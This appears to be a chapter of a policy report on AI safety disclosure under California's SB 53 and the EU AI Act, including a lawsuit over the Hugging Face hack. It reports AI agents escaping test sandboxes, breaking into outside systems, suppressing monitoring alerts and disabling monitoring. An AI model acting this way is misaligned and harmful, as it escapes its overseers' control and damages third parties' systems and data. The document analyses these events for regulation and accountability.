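In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its published framework required. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about how safely it tests its models. The suit relies on older laws about business practices and public nuisance, and makes no separate claim under SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

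### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman called it the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's published system for classifying and managing risk. The rating meant OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding to help cause significant cyber harm, especially if someone used it at scale.

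The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. It pointed to a part of the framework that requires models with High cyber risk to have special safeguards against their own misbehavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

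OpenAI answered that it didn't need them. The two readings of the framework differ by one condition:

- On the Midas Project's reading, High cyber risk is enough to trigger the safeguards.
- On OpenAI's reading, High cyber risk triggers them only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

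Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, and it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but does not disprove it, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind.

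If the clarification in the system card added a condition to OpenAI's framework, rather than explaining what the framework had always meant, it narrowed the framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its framework with a justification, and a sentence in a system card might not satisfy that duty. OpenAI could use the law's good-faith exception if accused of making a misleading statement, but the exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, which the law also penalizes.

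A representative of the attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed. This does not show that the office accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, whose meaning remains unsettled.

The Midas Project could make its case without seeing any confidential filing because the framework and the system card were both public. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. But a company that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them, and outsiders have no authority to ask for a ruling.

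### The reporting gap

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside both the disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53 mostly limits reportable incidents to those involving death, injury or a heightened catastrophic risk, and a break-in at another company can happen without any of these.

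California therefore had no mandatory incident report to compare with OpenAI's public account. It may hold an internal-use summary from OpenAI, but that summary doesn't have to mention any particular incident. By contrast, the robotaxi company Cruise had to report its October 2023 collision to a federal regulator, which gave officials more information to examine.

Federal law did not fill the gap. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, explained in September that a company that discovers alarming AI behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or a rule for its sector. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but an incident can endanger other people without being material.

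Without a filed report, readers had to reconstruct the event from what each company chose to publish. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if each company meant its own customers. A standard incident form could have included a question about whose data the agents reached.

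On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the act, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover an agent that broke into OpenAI's own systems and went no further, so the number of incidents reported under this definition could be well below the number the company knew about. With California's legislative session almost over, The Next Web reported that the changes might not pass in time.

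### How the investigations began

Before California acted, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from 14 other states wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. None of the 15 states has a frontier AI law like California's, so it made sense to start with general statutes.

The letter asks OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. One covers internal reviews and investigations of the July incident along with public statements about it, which would let the states compare what employees found with what the company announced. Others cover earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models and any complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing. The letter also demands that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

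The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way. The request was understandable after the break-in, but a company that stops testing for dangerous abilities stops producing the results that SB 53 requires it to summarize for the public.

Alabama followed with its own investigation. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena for documents and data to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws.

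In September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. By then, he said, the inquiry had widened to other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The subpoena let the state demand information that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to file.

### What the complaint alleges

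California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of giving customers and the public misleading assurances about its safety practices. The table compares those assurances, as the complaint describes them, with the facts it alleges.

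| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| Its test environments were secure enough to keep models from breaking out | It has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
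| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed safeguards during experiments and training, and failed to follow its own internal policies |

These are allegations, and they are not equally strong. The second allegation is the easiest to check because, according to the state, OpenAI itself says it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. If OpenAI heard about a multi-day attack from the victim, it will have difficulty defending a promise of constant oversight. The missing safeguards are weaker evidence of deception, because testers often switch safeguards off on purpose. It matters more whether OpenAI contained those tests as securely as it had said.

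The case will depend heavily on the exact wording and dates of OpenAI's statements, but the complaint's introduction only paraphrases the assurances. A judge may treat "robust monitoring" as too vague to mislead anyone, while a specific promise that models could not reach the internet would be easier to prove false. The state must also show what OpenAI knew when it made each statement. A problem the company discovered in October does not make an assurance from the previous year dishonest unless OpenAI already had signs of trouble or repeated the assurance afterwards.

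The complaint also alleges incidents beyond Hugging Face, including attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. It says that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI knew about the June incident at the time, that would help the state show that the company had a warning. If OpenAI found out only later, the incident would be better evidence of poor monitoring than of deception.

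Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's early October disclosure that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Using these publications against the company is fair if they contradict what it said elsewhere. But other developers may publish less if they see that candid reports can end up in a complaint.

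### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The complaint contains one direct comparison between a figure OpenAI gave a regulator and a figure it published. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

The gap between the two totals looks like selective reporting but does not prove it. OpenAI might have published only the incidents that affected outsiders, or only those it had finished investigating. It might have counted a series of related escapes as one incident in public and as several for the state. Or it might have left out the most embarrassing cases. A reconciliation rule would have required OpenAI to show how it got from 80 to 27, and readers could then have judged its reasons.

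The state may not be able to explain the difference either. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, which described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, OpenAI's public and private accounts were consistent in the sense that the regulator received little more than the public did. A rule that only required the two accounts to match would not have helped, because Bonta's office wanted more detail than OpenAI had published.

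Attorney General Bonta's public wording is less precise than his court filing. The complaint says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 comparable attacks. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure covers cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

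### Why the state used general consumer law

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. SB 53 is not one of the claims, and neither the caption nor the introduction mentions it. The new act could still matter, because the state can use a violation of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful.

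The complaint's introduction does not explain this choice, but SB 53 would have been a poor fit. Its reporting duties apparently did not cover the incident, so the state could not sue OpenAI for failing to file a report. Its bans on misleading statements apply only to statements about catastrophic risk or its management, and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The state would have had to show that a promise about secure test environments concerned one of these subjects, and OpenAI could still have argued that it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

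The Unfair Competition Law avoids most of these problems. It applies to statements on any subject, and the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, not that the company intended to deceive. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's statements. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court could accept that argument even if every public assurance had been accurate.

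The older laws also offer more remedies than SB 53, which relies on fines. California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations.

Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller than under SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant compared with up to $1 million. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If the court instead counted one violation for each user who received a misleading assurance, as the state will presumably prefer, the maximum for a million users would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

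General consumer law therefore gives California a workable case, but only after the event. It doesn't require regular filings, define a loss-of-control incident or specify how companies should count them. If the state wins, other developers will know that some assurances are risky to make, but they still won't know whether to publish a count of 27 or 80.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since the incident. He said the company had published detailed technical reports and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. When Bonta's office served its subpoena, Pusateri said OpenAI was continuing a broader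 review of model activity and had notified the affected organizations.

The public record supports part of this. OpenAI announced the July incident although SB 53 did not appear to require it. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed their controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* notes that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and much more spending on its ability to intervene. A company that wanted to hide the problem is unlikely to have published this or asked for a stricter state law. But most of these steps came after the attack, and the state's case is largely about what OpenAI said and did before it.

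The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. A court may have to examine the subpoena responses to determine which account is closer to the truth.

Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other companies' disclosures lend this some support. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web, and CNA reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The argument helps against the nuisance claim, because a problem shared by the whole industry is less likely to come from one company's culture. It is weaker against the claim about misleading statements, because if every developer knew that its agents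 might escape, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about what it promised.

No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK covered the filing. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

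## Model reports and public summaries in the European Union

California had to subpoena OpenAI for details of its safety testing, but in the European Union, developers that have signed a voluntary code give the regulator a long report on each of their most advanced models around the time of its release. The report contains the developer's test results and methods. The public receives at most a summary, and the code does not require developers to calculate the summary's figures in the same way as those in the report.

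### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models*, the versatile models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Every provider must publish a summary of the content used for training, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A systemic risk comes from abilities at the frontier of the field and could affect health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

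In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to meet these duties. Following it does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta must still obey the Act, but it has not committed to providing a Model Report, so the Commission would probably have to request comparable information case by case.

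### What goes into a Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires a Model Report to contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The developer must also explain:

- how it ran each test, which tasks the test contained and how it scored them;
- how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, a process known as *elicitation*;
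- how the scores compare between versions of the model, between test settings and, where possible, with human results;
- what access and resources its own testers and any outside evaluators had.

Developers must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant test, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the report, can ask for more. Samples can expose faults that a score doesn't show. In the hypothetical intrusion test, 30 of the 200 single attempts broke down. The chance of including at least one broken run would be about 56% if the developer drew five samples from all 200 attempts, but zero if it discarded the broken runs before sampling.

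The Code also sets a minimum standard for how rigorously a developer must test. The developer's elicitation must at least match what the attackers in its own risk scenarios could manage. Its testers need suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough money and staff to find and fix software bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the score. For the intrusion test, these requirements favour a figure near 50% over one near 3%. They don't determine the exact number, because the Code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods without specifying a protocol. One developer might assume that a realistic attacker makes ten attempts, and another might assume fifty.

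The report must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when fully elicited. This comparison and the scores for each setting should show the AI Office both the 3% and the 50%, and much of the reason for the gap. A reconciliation rule would produce nearly the same report, except that here only the regulator reads it. The developer would also have to include the unreported second test of 60 tasks if it was relevant to a systemic risk, although the developer is the first to judge whether it was.

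Signatories must usually also use independent evaluators. They can skip this if they searched properly and found nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The Model Report then includes any available reports from the evaluators, or explains why there were none. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that is free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions. An agreement like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI a legal right to block some conclusions, may conflict with that definition.

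Developers should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. A developer can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report immediately. In the interim report, the developer must argue that the risks are acceptable and describe any changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include test results. A developer could therefore publish a figure of 3% in a system card about three weeks before it gives the AI Office any figure.

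After that, the filing should reflect the current product better than the quarterly summaries under the US state laws do. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a version number and a list of changes. An official could then distinguish two versions that share a name, such as OpenAI's July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, if the difference was large enough to trigger an update.

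### What the public gets

The Code's measure on public summaries requires signatories to publish "a summarised version" of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" and of the safeguards. Signatories leave out "sensitive commercial information" and details that would weaken the safeguards if published.

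The measure does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the developer decides first. The developer could argue that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. Researchers could reply that it is nearly always necessary because outsiders catch mistakes that a developer and a small regulator miss. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the measure as calling for summaries when they are needed to reduce risks, which does not settle this disagreement.

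Developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to expect greater danger. Weak testing could therefore deprive readers of the entire summary, not just one figure. To guard against this, the Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, but the developer runs the comparison.

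The measure does not require developers to publish a figure, or to use the report's method if they do. Elsewhere the Code accepts estimates of risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and a developer could use one of these in its summary without giving a figure. If the developer instead published the 3% and left out the 50%, the AI Office could object that a text that omits the report's main finding is not a summarised version of it. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the ordinary meaning of "summarised" and would not apply to figures in an announcement or an interview.

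The arrangement also falls short of a same-document rule, because a new, shorter document written for the public does not show where information was left out. In Illinois, readers of a redacted audit report should at least be able to see that a score is missing.

The Code does not prescribe a format for the summary, so a developer could probably use its system card, as it can for a transparency report in California. There would then be no separate EU summary to check the system card against. Only the AI Office and the developer could make the one useful comparison left, between the system card and the confidential Model Report.

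The public has a better chance of seeing the higher number through outside testers. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could therefore report a success rate with safeguards off even if the developer had published only the 3%. The two figures would probably come from different tests, though, so a gap between them would raise the question of selective reporting without proving it.

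### Training data: one number, several precisions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* includes a documentation form that asks for the size of a model's training data at different levels of precision, depending on who will read the answer. The authorities see an answer only if the AI Office requests it.

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
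|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training time | Days | A range | Not included |

The Act separately requires a public summary of training content, which may include some of the same information in condensed form. Suppose a developer trained a model on 14 trillion tokens (fragments of text that a model processes). It would report 1.4 × 10¹³ to the AI Office and could report 1 × 10¹³ to a national authority. If its public summary gave a range of 10 to 20 trillion, the three figures would differ but all be correct. An official could confirm the published range in seconds by checking that it includes 14 trillion.

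The rounder figure is less useful for this check. A developer that used 9.6 trillion tokens could also report 1 × 10¹³ to the national authority, which would seem to fit the published range even though the true amount is just below it. The AI Office would have the figure 9.6 × 10¹² and would see the mismatch.

Both documents also have to count tokens the same way. If the developer trained twice on the same 7 trillion tokens, it could count 7 trillion or 14 trillion, and only the larger figure falls inside the range. The form helps because it has developers state the unit of measurement and give separate totals for training, testing and validation data. But if a developer counts repeats in only one of the documents, the figures could still appear to conflict when they don't. For the amount of computation, developers can describe their own method on the form until the Commission adopts rules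 that prescribe one.

A range works well here because people who use the public figure rarely need the exact number. A researcher comparing two models, or a publisher wondering how much text a developer collected, can learn a good deal from the order of magnitude. A range also lets the developer keep a commercially sensitive number from its competitors.

Safety scores are much less suited to ranges. If developers had to publish success rates in bands of 25 percentage points, the intrusion test scores of 3%, 9%, 18% and 24% would all fall in the lowest band. Readers could not distinguish the 3% from a guarded model on a single attempt from the 24% from an unguarded one. Dropping the invalid runs would then raise the score for the same 48 solved tasks from 24% to 28.2%, moving it into the next band even though only the calculation had changed. A range would help only if it ran from the lowest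 result to the highest and included the conditions for each.

### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Future of Life Institute notes that models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

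During the grace period, officials needed developers' voluntary cooperation to test models themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission could read what the developers chose to publish about both models but could not rerun the tests.

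The European Commission can now demand information, access models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

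The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. With that access, the Commission or its appointed experts could run the 200 intrusion tasks themselves, with and without safeguards, and compare the results with both the Model Report and the system card.

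The regulation gives the Commission five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. This helps the Commission penalise selective reporting, which may take years to come to light.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that developers can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, and that the request must warn them of this. A developer that contests the Commission's preliminary findings must submit information that is "correct, complete and not misleading". The Commission can reopen a case it closed on the basis of false information.

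Developers submit Model Reports without a formal request, so it is less clear that the penalty for misleading answers to such requests covers a false report. The Commission can avoid this problem by formally requesting the same results. A developer that repeated a false figure in its answer would then risk a fine, whether or not the penalty covers the original report.

These penalties protect the Commission, not readers of a system card. A developer that tells the Commission 50% and advertises 3% has answered the Commission correctly. Someone who thought the advertisement was misleading would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's general ban on misleading commercial practices, which mainly concerns consumers' buying decisions. The Commission could ask the developer to explain the difference if it needed the answer to check compliance with the Act. That explanation would be something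 like a reconciliation of the two figures, but the regulation restricts disclosure of business secrets and gives access to the case file to the accused company, not the public.

All this depends on officials having time to read the reports. The AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. They had assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years. Forty people could probably compare a dozen Model Reports with the matching system cards, but not hundreds.

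### The first information requests

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has said that it prefers informal talks with companies and will use its formal powers where talks are not enough. It used those powers within a month of getting them. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August 2026, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late if Borak's report is right.

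Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Borak's total seems to include both sets, so the number of companies in each is uncertain.

The second set of requests shows that the EU is still far from checking published figures against filings. The duty to publish a training summary had applied to new models for a year, but dozens of companies had apparently published nothing that an official could compare with a filing. Some of them may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. By 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the recipients, Arab 48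 reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude those still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico says this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

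The outcome will decide whether the EU has the same reporting gap as California. Under the Code, a signatory whose model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's role. The report must cover the victims, the harm and the chain of events. If OpenAI had owed such a report in July, officials could have checked its public statement about customer data against it, but if the lawyers are right, the Act did not require one.

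## Energy figures for AI models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's energy use as well as safety results. The requirement took effect before the EU had settled how to calculate energy use. Two developers can therefore record very different figures for the same work, and a single developer can publish a different figure from the one it recorded.

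### The duty in Annex XI

Annex XI of the Act requires a developer's technical documentation to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that doesn't know the consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The annex does not specify which equipment to count or whether to include failed training runs.

The European Parliament's 2023 position on the AI Act included mandatory energy reporting and Commission guidance on measuring environmental impact, according to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024), a legal and technical analysis. Negotiators then weakened the environmental provisions, especially on the energy that models use once they are in service. Irina Orssich, a Commission official responsible for AI policy, said the subject had come up in the negotiations but "it was hardly possible to measure it", Euronews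 (2024) reported. The final Act kept a duty to document energy use and let the Commission set the method later.

Developers currently choose their own method for measuring a model's energy use. The documentation form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks for training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and a description of how the developer measured or estimated it. Authorities receive this figure, like the others on the form, only on request. Companies that build on the model and the public don't receive it, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. Ebert and colleagues object that this secrecy weakens public oversight and market pressure, since customers who would prefer a model that uses less energy have no official figures to compare.

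For *inference*, the work a trained model does to answer requests, the form asks for the hardware used and the number of computing operations in a task of the developer's choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens. It doesn't ask for electricity use, on the grounds that this depends on more than the model. The energy used in training also depends on the chips and the building, but the form does ask for that figure.

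Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers inference. The Code includes it in a model's energy consumption, while Ebert and colleagues read Annex XI as covering only development. They would cover inference by interpreting the Act's duty to inform downstream companies as including the computing resources that inference needs. On either reading, the form gives officials no electricity figure for inference, which over time often uses far more energy than development.

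### When a developer can answer "N/A"

A developer may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot estimate the amount because a computing or hardware provider has not supplied critical information. It must then state what kind of information it lacks.

This should be rare, because the form also asks developers how many days of chip time they used. Its sample answer is 400,000 days on Nvidia's A100 chips and 200,000 days on the newer H100s. Suppose the chips draw at most 400 and 700 watts respectively:

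- the A100s use 400,000 × 24 hours × 0.4 kilowatts, or 3,840 megawatt-hours;
- the H100s use 200,000 × 24 hours × 0.7 kilowatts, or 3,360 megawatt-hours.

The total is 7,200 megawatt-hours. Ebert and colleagues warn that this kind of estimate is usually too high, because chips rarely run at full power. It also leaves out the memory and fans around the chips. But Annex XI accepts estimates, so a developer that can report its chip time can nearly always report its energy use too. An official who received the chip time but an "N/A" for energy use could quickly calculate the estimate.

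Missing information is a more serious problem when the developer tries to count the energy used by the whole data centre. Data centres measure their overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), which is the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The global average in 2023 was 1.58, according to Ebert and colleagues. At that ratio, the 7,200 megawatt-hours would become about 11,400. A developer that rents its chips may not know the site's PUE. The data-centre operator knows it, but the AI Act does not directly bind the operator. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act partly remedies this by requiring operators to tell customers each year how much energy is attributable to them.

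Either total would be acceptable on the form if the developer described its method. A developer could truthfully document 11,400 megawatt-hours and publish 7,200.

Reported and published figures could also differ because the form doesn't specify whether "training" includes *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training for particular tasks. Ebert and colleagues cite measurements for the model Bloomz-7B, whose main training used 51,686 kilowatt-hours and whose fine-tuning used another 7,571. The entry would be 52 megawatt-hours without fine-tuning and 59 with it.

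### Lagodinsky's complaint to the Ombudsman

Soon after the Code appeared, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called the "N/A" option a major loophole and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, published in July). By the end of October he had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violated the Act's binding text and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

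The wording of the Act supports him. Where a developer doesn't know its energy use, Annex XI provides for an estimate based on computing resources, not an exemption. The Code does, however, limit the "N/A" option to cases where an estimate is impossible. Following the Code doesn't prove compliance, so the AI Office could still reject "N/A" from a signatory. But a company that had filled in the form as instructed would have a strong argument against a fine.

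The Commission had told Lagodinsky that its role was only to decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not to amend it. This position is awkward because the Commission must then either reject the whole Code over a single defective entry or leave that entry unchanged.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) records. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* sets out what she wanted from the Commission:

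- a response to Lagodinsky's specific concerns about energy reporting;
- an explanation of why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code;
- its reasoning on whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code "general validity" across the EU.

Lagodinsky himself had suggested the implementing act so that the Code would apply uniformly. But the act alone would not solve his problem, because if the Commission approved the Code unchanged, the "N/A" option would gain general validity too.

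European Ombudsman Anjinho asked for a first meeting by 20 March and closed the inquiry on 8 October. She announced the outcome in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). She cannot order the Commission to act, so her encouragement does not change the form.

### How much energy a prompt uses

Developers may prefer to publish the energy used by a single prompt, which is easier to picture than thousands of megawatt-hours. In an August 2025 paper on the environmental impact of serving its AI models, Google reportedly estimated that a median text prompt used about 0.10 watt-hours under a narrow measurement boundary and about 0.24 under a wide one.

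Cooling and other building overhead are unlikely to account for most of that gap. Even at the global average PUE of 1.58, overhead would raise 0.10 watt-hours only to about 0.16. The rest has to come from differences in which equipment and which running time the two boundaries count. A hypothetical prompt shows how such differences can add up:

| What the developer counts | Energy added (watt-hours) | Running total (watt-hours) |
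|---|---|---|
| AI chips while they work on the prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Other processors and memory in the same servers | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| A share of the servers kept idle for busy periods | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Cooling and power losses, at a PUE of 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

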